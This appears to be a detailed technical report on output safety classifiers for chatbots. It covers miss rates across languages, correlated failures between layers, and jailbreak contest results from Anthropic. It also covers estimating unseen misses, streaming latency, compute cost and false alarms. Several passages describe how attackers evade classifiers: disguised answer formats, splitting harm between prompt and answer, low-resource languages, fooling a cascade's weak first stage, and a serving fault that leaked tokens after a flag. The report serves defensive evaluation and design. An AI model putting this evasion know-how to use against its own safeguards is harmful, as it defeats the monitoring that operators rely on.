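Misses also vary by language. On a test translated into 17 languages, Astroware's multilingual classifier missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. The English figure doesn't contradict the 19.5% in the table, because it comes from a different test and a different model. If the input filter is weak in Hindi too, an attack in Hindi is more likely to pass both layers than you would expect from the English miss rates.

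### Blind spots that many classifiers share

Getting the two classifiers from different companies should help an operator avoid some shared weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) used Chinese-language safety questions to test seven programs that judge answers. All seven missed most of the harmful answers in one kind of disguised format. Other failures were particular to one program, so a second program could have caught them.

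The paper found that some programs relied on the task's apparent format or the user's apparent intent instead of the answer's meaning. They seemed to treat requests to transform a text as low-risk even when the result was still harmful. This resembles HaloGuard's original fault, since the verdict depends almost entirely on the request.

A high catch rate in such tests can be misleading, because a classifier can achieve one by flagging nearly everything. One of the seven, PolyGuard, appeared strong on role-play attacks, but it also flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of the safe answers to three kinds of role-play prompt.

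*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes another weakness, in which classifiers take the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is safe. The weakness was widespread across the nine classifiers tested, which came from six families, and was generally worse in smaller models. The paper links it to training data. Safety-trained models write many of the example answers, so refusals and "safe" labels tend to go together. Classifiers from unrelated companies can learn the same shortcut if the companies build their data in the same way. The researchers reduced the weakness by adjusting a few of a classifier's internal components, without retraining the whole model.

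### Judging the prompt and the answer together

When Anthropic used a separate classifier for each side of an exchange, attackers could split the evidence of harm between the two sides. In the contest described earlier, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The difference in rates could easily be due to chance.

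If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had about a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, which received 226,000 of the 921,000 attempts. Under an exact test, the probability that two or fewer would turn up there is about 0.25. A gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore appear in about one comparison in four even if the design made no difference.

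The true uncertainty is larger because the test treats every attempt as independent, although one skilled person may make thousands of attempts and find several vulnerabilities. The count of attempts also depends on the classifiers, because Cunningham and colleagues included only users who had more than 5% of their prompts refused. They did this to exclude people using the free access for something else, but the rule would also exclude an attacker whose prompts nearly always passed.

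The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues give this difference little weight because earlier Anthropic work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

Other results also favour the newer design. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system got it to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and attackers reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. The exchange classifier had one such vulnerability, which took 100 hours. Anthropic's two later systems, which also judge answers together with prompts, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same exact test against the older pair gives a probability of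 about 0.045. This is moderate evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but weaker evidence that the exchange design is the reason, because the later systems also used newer classifier models and the contest had changed its rewards and half of its questions.

Attackers who hide the harm in both the request and the answer often get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions, using two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. It got 74.2% right without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under the two attacks. Some of the exchanges that both layers miss are therefore less dangerous than they would be if the attacks didn't reduce accuracy. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less, which is a reason not to rely on this effect.

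### Why two checks fail on the same attacks

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the simplest estimate of the share of attacks that both miss. This assumes independence, meaning that the output classifier is as good at catching attacks the filter missed as attacks the filter caught.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares arrangements of safeguards by multiplying their miss rates, but warns that the layers' misses are not independent in some known cases. Layers built from the same family of models tend to be fooled by the same input. Layers that can't read a language fail together on everything in that language, so multiplying English miss rates doesn't give the combined miss rate for a service in India.

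The available measurements suggest that safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested seven safeguards around one open model against the same attacker. The researchers measured overlap with φ, which is 0 when two safeguards' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail on the same attacks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the fifteen pairs for which they could calculate it. More attacks got through the whole set than multiplying the individual miss rates would predict. Using different suppliers is only a partial remedy, since models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong, according to research the paper cites.

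Nearly all of these associations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests the safeguards failed together mainly because some attacks are hard for all of them. Someone trying to fix the problem would therefore do better to study the hard attacks than to look for flaws that two classifiers share. The multiplied estimate is still unreliable, because real attacks are a mixture of easy and hard ones.

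These experiments used single messages and fairly weak safeguards, and stronger safeguards are difficult to study. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that φ is undefined for a safeguard that never fails in a test and reveals very little about one that almost never does. In that paper's own experiment, one classifier blocked 96% of the attack prompts, and its φ with every other safeguard fell towards zero because it had so few failures to compare. Researchers can therefore learn little about how much the strongest safeguards' failures overlap unless they have attackers who can beat those safeguards regularly.

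One way to reduce the overlap is to use classifiers that work from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe, which reads the protected model's activations, with two external classifiers, which are separate language models trained to read the conversation. They ranked jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score and measured how similar the rankings were. The probe's ranking was less similar to the larger external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings were to each other, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers conclude that a probe and an external classifier err more independently than two external classifiers do.

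Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier also stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the external classifier equally worked almost as well. Anthropic has also claimed that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. That would be another advantage for probes, but the company's announcement describes no test of it.

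### Estimating the misses that nobody saw

An operator can't see the attacks that escaped both layers, but could try to estimate their number from the attacks that at least one layer caught. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the lake. Here the input filter makes the first catch and the output classifier makes the second.

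*Some general points regarding Ledberg and Wennberg*, a note in a medical statistics journal, gives the standard formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\,(m + n_2)}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ is the number caught the first time, m is the number caught both times, $n_2$ is the number caught only the second time, and $\hat N$ is the estimated total. (The m in this formula is a count, not the miss rate used earlier.)

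Suppose an operator runs 1,000 test attacks, all of which get a harmful answer from the model, and lets both classifiers judge every exchange. The input filter catches 900 and the output classifier catches 800, with 760 caught by both. The output classifier alone catches 40, which are the second-layer flags, and the input filter alone catches 140. Together they catch 940, so 60 attacks escape both.

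Without using the true total of 1,000 attacks, the formula estimates 900 × 800 / 760, or about 947. At least one classifier caught 940 attacks, so the estimate is only 7 escapes, when there were really 60.

The error comes from assuming that the output classifier's catch rate is the same for attacks the filter caught and attacks the filter missed. The classifier caught 760 of the 900 attacks that the filter caught, or 84%. If its 40 flags were also 84% of the attacks that the filter missed, there would be about 47 such attacks, and 7 would be uncaught. In fact the filter missed 100 attacks, and the classifier caught only 40% of them.

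Multiplying the miss rates also gives a wrong answer. The filter missed 10% of attacks and the output classifier missed 20%, so the product is 2%, or 20 attacks. This estimate is closer because its miss rates come from the known total, but it still assumes the two layers fail independently. The φ between their failures in this example is 0.33, near the bottom of the range in the seven-safeguard experiment. Even a fairly mild association can therefore make the capture-recapture estimate about eight times too low.

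A mixture of easy and hard attacks could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose 800 of the attacks are easy, and the input filter catches all of them while the output classifier misses 80 (10%). The other 200 are heavily disguised, and the filter misses 100 of them (50%) while the output classifier misses 120 (60%). If the two layers fail independently within each group, both miss 60 of the disguised attacks and none of the easy ones.

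| | Easy attacks | Disguised attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the input filter | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Caught by the output classifier | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Caught by both | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Escaped both | 0 | 60 | 60 |

If the operator could sort the caught attacks into these groups, the formula would work. For the disguised group, it gives the correct answer, 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. But there may be a third group that neither classifier ever catches. Those attacks would not appear in any of the counts, so no calculation from the counts could reveal them.

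*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use this method to count disease cases from overlapping sets of records, explains that the estimate is too low when being in one set makes a case more likely to be in another, and too high when it makes a case less likely to be there. The review strongly recommends using three or more sets, because two aren't enough to check for such an association.

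A third source doesn't settle the matter. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) used three official lists, containing 192,551 people between them, to estimate the number of people with a serious drug problem in England. Four statistical models with different assumptions about how the lists were related all fitted the data perfectly, so the lists couldn't show which model was right. The models' estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes the same point in general terms and advises against any estimate when nobody can justify an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones.

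Jones, Hickman and colleagues were especially concerned about referrals. If the police send someone to a treatment service, that person appears on both lists, but the second appearance gives no information about how many people are on neither list. Moderation systems can have similar overlaps. In a cascade, the second classifier receives only what the first one sends it. In an exchange classifier, one model judges the prompt and then the answer, so a suspicious prompt can raise the answer's score. Counting such overlaps as two separate catches would make the system appear to miss fewer attacks than it does.

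The formula also needs a count of the attacks that both classifiers caught, which many services don't have. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) applies capture-recapture to two inspectors checking the same products, much like two classifiers checking the same exchanges, and its method requires a count of the defects that both inspectors found. A service that blocks every flagged prompt has no such count unless it lets the model answer some of those prompts without showing the user the answers.

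Outside evidence can help choose between estimates. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015) estimated the number of people who inject drugs in Bristol. Five models fitted the data equally well but gave totals from 2,740 to 6,890. The estimates agreed much better after the researchers limited one list to people who had recently started treatment and had not been referred from another list. They then added records of drug-related deaths and settled on 2,770. A chatbot operator could similarly use evidence that doesn't come from either classifier, such as user reports or attacks that outside researchers disclose.

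The most reliable fix is to make one of the catches random. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes this for disease testing in a closed community. People who feel at risk come forward for tests, and the organisers also test a random sample of everyone. The random sample is independent of who came forward, so the standard formula becomes valid. An operator could do the same by having people read a random sample of exchanges, whether or not the classifiers flagged them. In a random 100 of the 1,000 test attacks, readers should find about six that escaped both classifiers. That would give an estimate of about 60 missed attacks in the full set, give or take 20 or so.

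Missed attacks are much harder to find in live traffic because attacks are rare there. In the earlier invented example of 10 million exchanges, the output classifier missed 400 new bypasses, or one in 25,000 exchanges. Readers would have to go through about 25,000 randomly chosen exchanges to find each one. Operators could read fewer if they sampled more heavily from exchanges with middling scores and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards, but attacks that score as low as ordinary conversation would take just as much reading to find. Readers would also have to recognise disguised answers, and even trained annotators often disagree about undisguised ones.

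## What does the second layer cost in delay, computing and wrongly stopped answers?

An output classifier can make a chatbot slower, more expensive to run and more likely to cut off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues required their classifiers to be cheap enough for everyday use, to let the first words of an answer appear promptly, and to raise few enough false alarms that ordinary users would not be frustrated. An operator can often reduce one of these problems by accepting more of another.

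### Four ways to time the check

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it. The operator can check the whole answer before showing any of it, hold back a short stretch of text (a buffer) and check that first, check the text as it appears, or check the answer after the user has seen all of it.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds. The harmful content starts after token 200, and the classifier flags the answer when it reads token 230.

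| When the check happens | Wait before the first word | Harmful tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before any text appears | 10 seconds, plus the check itself | 0 |
| With 20 tokens held back | 0.4 seconds | 10 |
| In parallel, with text shown at once | None | 30 |
| After the whole answer has appeared | None | 300 |

At 50 tokens per second, the 20-token buffer delays the first word by 0.4 seconds. After that, the text arrives at the usual speed, and the operator can release the last 20 tokens as soon as the classifier has read them. When the classifier flags token 230, the user has seen 210 tokens, of which 10 are harmful.

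*HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer to operators who can't tolerate any leaked text on the most severe subjects. But a buffer hides everything only if the classifier reacts within the buffer's length. Li, Sheng and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful answers after about 75 words on average, or roughly 100 tokens. A 20-token buffer would hide only about the last 15 of those words, and hiding all 75 would take a buffer of about two seconds.

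Waiting for the whole answer before checking it suits short replies and jobs where nobody is watching the screen. A 30-token reply would appear only 0.6 seconds late. In a live chat, however, users could no longer read long replies as the model writes them.

If the operator checks an answer only after showing it, the only remedy is to withdraw the text. At 50 tokens a second the model writes far faster than people read, so an ordinary user may have read only a few lines before the answer disappears. Someone who wants the harmful text can easily save a copy, so withdrawal protects people who stumble on it much better than it stops attackers.

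Parallel checking also depends on the answer stopping as soon as the classifier flags it. In Anthropic's contest for the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, one attacker's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the serving software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, or about two and a half seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. Because the fault was outside the classifier, operators need to test the whole service against attacks, not only the classifier.

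### When does a checker keep up with the model?

A classifier that runs in parallel scores one token while the model writes the next. It adds no delay as long as scoring a token takes less time than writing one. Kavumba and colleagues express this as a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar g}, \qquad L_{\text{extra}} = \max\left(0, \lceil \rho \rceil - 1\right)$$

Here r is the time the classifier needs for a decision, $\bar g$ is the model's average time per token, and $L_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of extra tokens that reach the user before the classifier stops the answer. If ρ is below 1, the decision on a token arrives before the next token. If ρ is 1.5, one extra token reaches the user.

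The StreamGuard classifiers took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, and one with 70 billion took 99.2, so every classifier kept up with both chatbots on average. The slowest classifier used 97% of the time the smaller chatbot took to write a token, which leaves almost no room for a slow step. With the larger chatbot, it used less than a tenth of the available time.

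The formula is optimistic for ratios above 1. With a ratio of 1.5, a classifier that scored tokens one at a time would have scored 200 by the time the model had written 300, and the gap would keep growing. To hold the gap at one or two tokens, the classifier has to score all the waiting tokens in one step.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports that on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, a classifier step takes 22.2 milliseconds when it follows a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds when it follows 64 at once. The paper also gives the second figure as 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer, which is the step's time divided by 64. Operators can use this measure of chip time to work out how many chips to buy. The delay is still 23.7 milliseconds, because each user's token waits for the whole step to finish before it gets a verdict.

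At that speed, one chip can follow 64 answers at once if the model writes each one at no more than about 42 tokens a second. The model in the example above writes 50 tokens a second, which would be slightly too fast unless the classifier processed two tokens per step. With the 70-billion-parameter chatbot, HaloGuard would be about four times as fast as it needs to be.

A smaller classifier isn't necessarily faster. HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters but takes more than twice as long per step as StreamGuard, which has 8 billion. Astroware attributes most of the single-answer time to the overhead of starting each calculation on the chip, and expects better software to reduce it substantially. Kavumba and colleagues also used standard, unoptimised software, so both sets of timings are probably slower than a large company could achieve. HaloGuard's time per step barely changed with the length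 of the answer, from 22.6 milliseconds after 128 tokens to 22.8 after 1,024.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, that a linear probe can avoid adding delay because it reads activations the chatbot computes anyway. Its score can be ready while the chatbot is still choosing its next token. A separate classifier can start only after that token exists, so it always lags by at least one step. Cascades add a further wait, but only for the small share of traffic sent to the second classifier.

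A small, separate classifier can read the prompt while the chatbot does, so it needn't delay the first word of the reply.

### How much computing do the classifiers use?

The January 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. A company that spent $1 million running the chatbot would have spent another $237,000 on the classifiers. The classifiers were language models, and at least one read every token.

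A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first uses the 2025 layout of a separate input filter and output classifier, but is a newer version than the one with the 23.7% overhead. The third is a cascade of two language models, and the fourth is a cascade that starts with a linear probe.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts |
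|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input filter and output classifier | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Cascade starting with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The computing figures are relative to the first system, so 100 doesn't mean that the classifiers use as much computing as the chatbot. If the separate pair still added roughly 24% to the chatbot's computing, the final system would add about 0.8%. That is only a rough guess, because the systems guarded different versions of Claude, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a bigger model's computing.

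Cunningham, Peng and colleagues concentrated on classifiers that read prompts, partly because input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a chatbot processes. Prompts can include long documents and the whole conversation so far, while a reply may be a few hundred words.

Reading the answer still takes a large part of the computing. The separate pair and the exchange classifier used the same size of model to read prompts, so that part should take about the same computing in both. It can't exceed 100, the pair's total, so at least 50 of the exchange classifier's 150, or a third, must come from reading answers. Answers are a small minority of the tokens, so checking an answer token seems to take much more computing than checking a prompt token. This is probably because the classifier can read a whole prompt at once but has to read the answer in small batches as the model writes it.

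A badly designed checker uses far more computing. Li, Sheng and colleagues point out that some existing tools use an ordinary classifier that rereads the growing answer from the beginning at each check. Checking a 500-token answer at every token this way means reading 125,250 tokens (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 500), about 250 times the length of the answer. Checking every 20 tokens reduces this to 6,500, still 13 times the length. A streaming classifier avoids the rereading by storing its earlier calculations and processing only the new tokens.

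### What does a cascade save?

The average cost of a two-stage cascade has a simple formula:

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the first classifier, which reads all traffic, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second.

In the two-stage system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system averages 0.333 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.433 units. Because the first classifier reads every exchange, it accounts for 77% of that average (0.333/0.433), which matches the share they report.

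By this arithmetic, the cascade should use 43% as much computing as running the second classifier on everything, a 2.3-fold saving. The measured saving over the exchange classifier was 5.4-fold, but a newer second-stage model and better serving software account for a threefold saving, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. This is less than the predicted 2.3, perhaps because the published figures are rounded or because suspicious exchanges are longer than average and so take more computing to process.

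The first classifier's threshold affects how much computing the system uses but not how many answers it refuses, because the first classifier only decides which exchanges get a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets. If the first stage uses a third as much computing as the second, escalating 20% of exchanges instead of 10% to catch more attacks would raise total computing from 0.433 to 0.533 of what running the second stage on every exchange would use, a modest increase of about 23%.

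Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that cascades have a serious weakness. If an attacker can make the weak first classifier confident that an exchange is harmless, the strong one never checks it. Tests on a fixed set of old attacks can hide this problem, because nobody wrote those attacks to fool the first classifier. On such a set, the researchers found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes and the first cleared many harmless items that the second would have wrongly flagged. An attacker who studies the first classifier could reverse that advantage.

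The later contests are better evidence, because people were attacking the cascades themselves. Attackers breached the two-stage cascade about as often as the exchange classifier, and the cascade used a fraction of the computing. But they needed 33 hours on average to find a serious breach in the cascade, less than for the exchange classifier.

### Why is a linear probe nearly free?

A language model used as a classifier has to run each token through all its parameters, whereas a linear probe only multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results.

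Cunningham and colleagues work through an example with a chatbot that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. The probe needs about 1/21,000 as many. It reads activations the chatbot has already computed, so even reading every layer adds almost no computation. Reading every layer is useful because probes that read fewer let more attacks through.

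With a probe as the first stage, $c_1$ is almost negligible, so total compute depends almost entirely on the share of traffic sent to the second stage. In the December 2025 trial on live traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5%. On the table's scale, the second-stage classifier would use about 50 if it read everything, a third of the exchange classifier's 150, so reading 5.5% should use about 2.75. The reported figure is 3.5. One possible reason is that when the probe flags an exchange late in an answer, the second classifier has to read the whole conversation from the start.

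Nearly all the computing here comes from escalation, so doubling the escalated share would nearly double the total, though it would still be small. In the cascade of two language models, the same doubling added only 23%. In a test on collected attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found settings at which the probe and the small classifier together let fewer attacks through than the small classifier alone, while using a hundredth of the computing. The live system saves less, using about a fourteenth of the computing needed to run that classifier on everything.

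Probes have other drawbacks. They flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all were set to refuse the same share of public conversations. Only someone who runs the chatbot can read its activations, so a business that rents access to another company's model usually can't add its own probe. A new chatbot also needs a new probe, while a classifier that reads text can guard any chatbot.

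### How often do the classifiers stop harmless answers?

The January 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. In the trial that ran through December 2025, the newest system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which lowers the extra refusals to 500 per million.

The separate pair in the table, which keeps the 2025 layout, was already down to 0.073%, so most of that fall doesn't come from the newest design. The newest system refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade (0.050% against 0.036%). The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences this small may not mean much, but the table doesn't show that each new design refused less than the one before.

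A flag rate also differs from a false positive rate because it includes correct flags. Out of a million requests, 500 flags could include 50 real attempts to get weapons information or 400. The false positive rate would then be 0.045% or 0.01%, and finding out which requires reading the flagged exchanges. A falling flag rate could mean that the classifier has started to miss attacks it used to catch.

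Even a low flag rate adds up for regular users. Someone who sends 20 requests a day sends 600 in a month. If flags were spread evenly across users, that person's chance of getting at least one in a month would be about 26% at a rate of 0.05%, and about 90% at 0.38%. But most people never ask about chemistry or microbes, so researchers and students in those subjects must get far more than their share of the wrong refusals.

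Public tests give much higher figures. HaloGuard's overall false positive rate of 14.3% hides large differences between the six English tests.

| Test | Safe answers wrongly flagged by HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.9% |
| XSTest | 5.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 17.7% |
| BeaverTails | 18.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.0% |

The same classifier with the same thresholds wrongly flagged none of the safe answers in one test and more than a quarter in another. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the harmless items were. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that the false positive rate would be much higher on a test set full of borderline cases than in typical use.

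The two systems also cover different subjects. HaloGuard's policies include everyday crime and privacy, where people disagree about what is harmful, while Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow set of weapons topics that rarely come up in ordinary conversations. Some of the flags counted as wrong would also be correct under Astroware's own policy.

Setting a threshold on public conversations gives a better, though still inexact, idea of live behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first three systems in the table to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live Claude traffic, so the WildChat rate was only about 1.4 to 2.8 times the live rate.

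### What does a wrong stop cost the user?

When a chatbot refuses a question at once, the user loses a few seconds and can rephrase it. Wrongly stopping an answer partway through wastes more time and can leave the user with a partial answer that is worse than none. Half a computer program usually doesn't run, and a nurse who asks about an overdose might see the dangerous dose but not the treatment in the next paragraph. The operator also loses the computing used for the unfinished answer.

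Anthropic's single flag rate combines both kinds of stop, so it can't show how many users would have been left with a fragment.

The three kinds of false alarm in *HaloGuard 2.0* affect different people and stop the answer at different points.

| Kind of false alarm | Example | Where the answer probably stops | Training data that reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy edge | An explanation of a software flaw so that engineers can fix it | At the most technical passage | Harmless answers on dangerous subjects at many levels of detail |
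| Innocent word | "Kill the lights" in a stage direction | At the word itself | Ordinary answers that use alarming words harmlessly |
| Harmful-sounding prompt | A safe answer to a question about poisons | In the first few words | Pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same prompt |

Policy-edge alarms do the most damage because they stop answers to professionals just as those answers become useful. Astroware lists security engineers, nurses and historians of chemical warfare among the people with good reasons to ask questions near the edge of a policy. Innocent-word alarms look arbitrary to the user, but they are the easiest to fix, because a classifier that requires several suspicious tokens in a row is much less likely to react to one word. An alarm caused by the prompt is little worse for the user than a refusal, since the answer has barely begun.

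Adding harmless examples of one kind doesn't fix other kinds of false alarm. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that only matched pairs remove the alarms driven by the prompt, and that extra harmless answers on dangerous subjects do not. Astroware's second round of training removed 38% of the false positives across the six tests, but the rate on Aegis 2.0 only fell from 27.7% to 27.0%, so none of the three remedies did much about whatever was causing the false alarms there.

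### Trading one cost for another

Raising the threshold makes the classifier wrongly stop fewer answers but miss more harmful ones. It also delays the stop on harmful answers that the classifier does catch, because the score takes longer to reach the higher threshold.

If a harmful answer's score is 0.1 when the harm begins and rises by 0.02 with each token, the classifier would reach a threshold of 0.5 after 20 tokens and 0.9 after 40. The table combines these delays with invented but plausible error rates.

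| Threshold | Harmless answers stopped, per 100,000 | Harmful answers missed | Harmful tokens shown before the stop, no buffer | Harmful tokens shown, 20-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 20% | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 35% | 40 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 95% of the wrong stops. The operator could hide the extra 20 harmful tokens by doubling the buffer, which at 50 tokens a second would delay the start of every answer by another 0.4 seconds. But the share of harmful answers that the classifier never flags also rises from 10% to 35%, and no buffer can stop those.

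The choice of stopping rule has the same effect. Li, Sheng and colleagues found that waiting for more flagged tokens before stopping made the flags more reliable but meant missing more harmful answers. The user also sees each extra flagged token, unless a buffer hides it. Partly for this reason, they recommend waiting for fewer than ten.

An operator can use more computing power instead. Kavumba and colleagues tested three sizes of StreamGuard on safe answers to alarming-sounding questions and on the Qwen team's test of how early classifiers stop harmful answers.

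| Parameters | Time per decision | Harmful answers stopped on time | Harmful answers never stopped | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 92.9% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 92.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

The largest classifier took three times as long as the smallest and was no better at stopping harm on time. It mainly reduced false alarms, and only by about six of the test's roughly 370 safe answers. For a service that already runs a good small classifier, a cascade looks like a much better use of extra computing than a larger classifier that runs on everything.

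No single threshold suits every classifier. Astroware's English model makes more misses (harmful answers it lets through) than false alarms (safe answers it flags), while its multilingual model made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses on its main test. *HaloGuard 2.0* advises operators to set each model's threshold according to its own errors. It also warns against choosing a separate threshold for each test. Separate thresholds raised the average F1 by about three points in Astroware's measurements, but operators of a live service can't use them because they don't know in advance what kind of conversation will come next.

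## What do developers do once an answer is flagged?

An operator has to decide in advance what the service does with a flagged answer. The table lists the main options, which a service can combine.

| Action | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the text | The answer up to the stop | Harmful text that has already appeared stays on the screen |
| Withdraw what was shown | A notice in place of the answer | Anyone who saved a copy keeps it |
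| Replace the answer with a refusal | A stock refusal | The operator has to hold the text back first, which causes a delay |
| Hand the request to another model | An answer from a less capable model | The second model may also give some harmful help |
| Let the answer finish and record it | The whole answer | The harm gets out |

### Stopping the text

When a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user is left with an incomplete response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what a business receives when this happens through the API, the interface that lets other programs call Claude. The business gets the text written so far, a code for a refusal, and usually the subject that triggered the stop. The API reports the response as successful, so a business that monitors only its error rate won't notice the refusal. The code distinguishes classifier stops from Claude's own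 refusals, which arrive as ordinary text.

The request that caused the stop also stays in the conversation, so the classifiers check it again at the next turn. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword that request, because otherwise the refusals continue.

Fragments are a particular problem when the model works as an agent, writing commands for other programs to run. In their Anthropic guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) tell developers to leave unfinished commands out when they continue the conversation. But nobody needs to read a command while the model is writing it, so a classifier could judge the whole command before any program runs it.

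### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version for vetted users, but more safeguards. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this is a far better experience for users than an outright refusal.

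The arrangement assumes that the danger comes from what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. If Opus 4.8 gives an attacker little that they couldn't find elsewhere, it can safely answer a question that Fable 5 shouldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, supports this for hacking. The classifiers fired on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the guarded model did almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. That result rules out extra help from Fable 5.1 on those tests, but not any harm that Opus 4.8 can do by itself.

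The handover is more awkward when the flag comes partway through an answer. Bricken and colleagues describe a system that keeps the text the user has already seen, marks where it ends, and has Opus 4.8 continue from there. Because this weaker model starts from text that a classifier has just flagged, a harmful opening could help it continue a harmful answer, so stopping the first model early is important. Opus 4.8 also has its own safety systems, which may block the continuation.

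### Why does a stop need stronger evidence than a record?

Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is when p is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The table applies this to three actions, with invented costs and benefits.

| Action | Cost if the answer is harmless | Benefit if it is harmful | Act when the probability of harm is above |
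|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Hand it to a weaker model | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Record it for review | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.0% |

Weak evidence is enough to record an answer, because a mistaken record only takes up storage and some reviewing time, while a mistaken stop ruins somebody's answer. This holds even though recording does less good, since the harmful text has already reached the user. Handing over is close to recording in this respect because a harmless user still gets an answer. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting the first classifier in a cascade flag loosely.

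The probability in the formula differs from the classifier's score. Where harm is rare, most answers that score 0.8 may be harmless. The best threshold also depends on the subject. For help with a biological weapon, B is so large that stopping the answer makes sense even when harm is unlikely. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic used this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company expected many false alarms but thought that misuse could be catastrophic.

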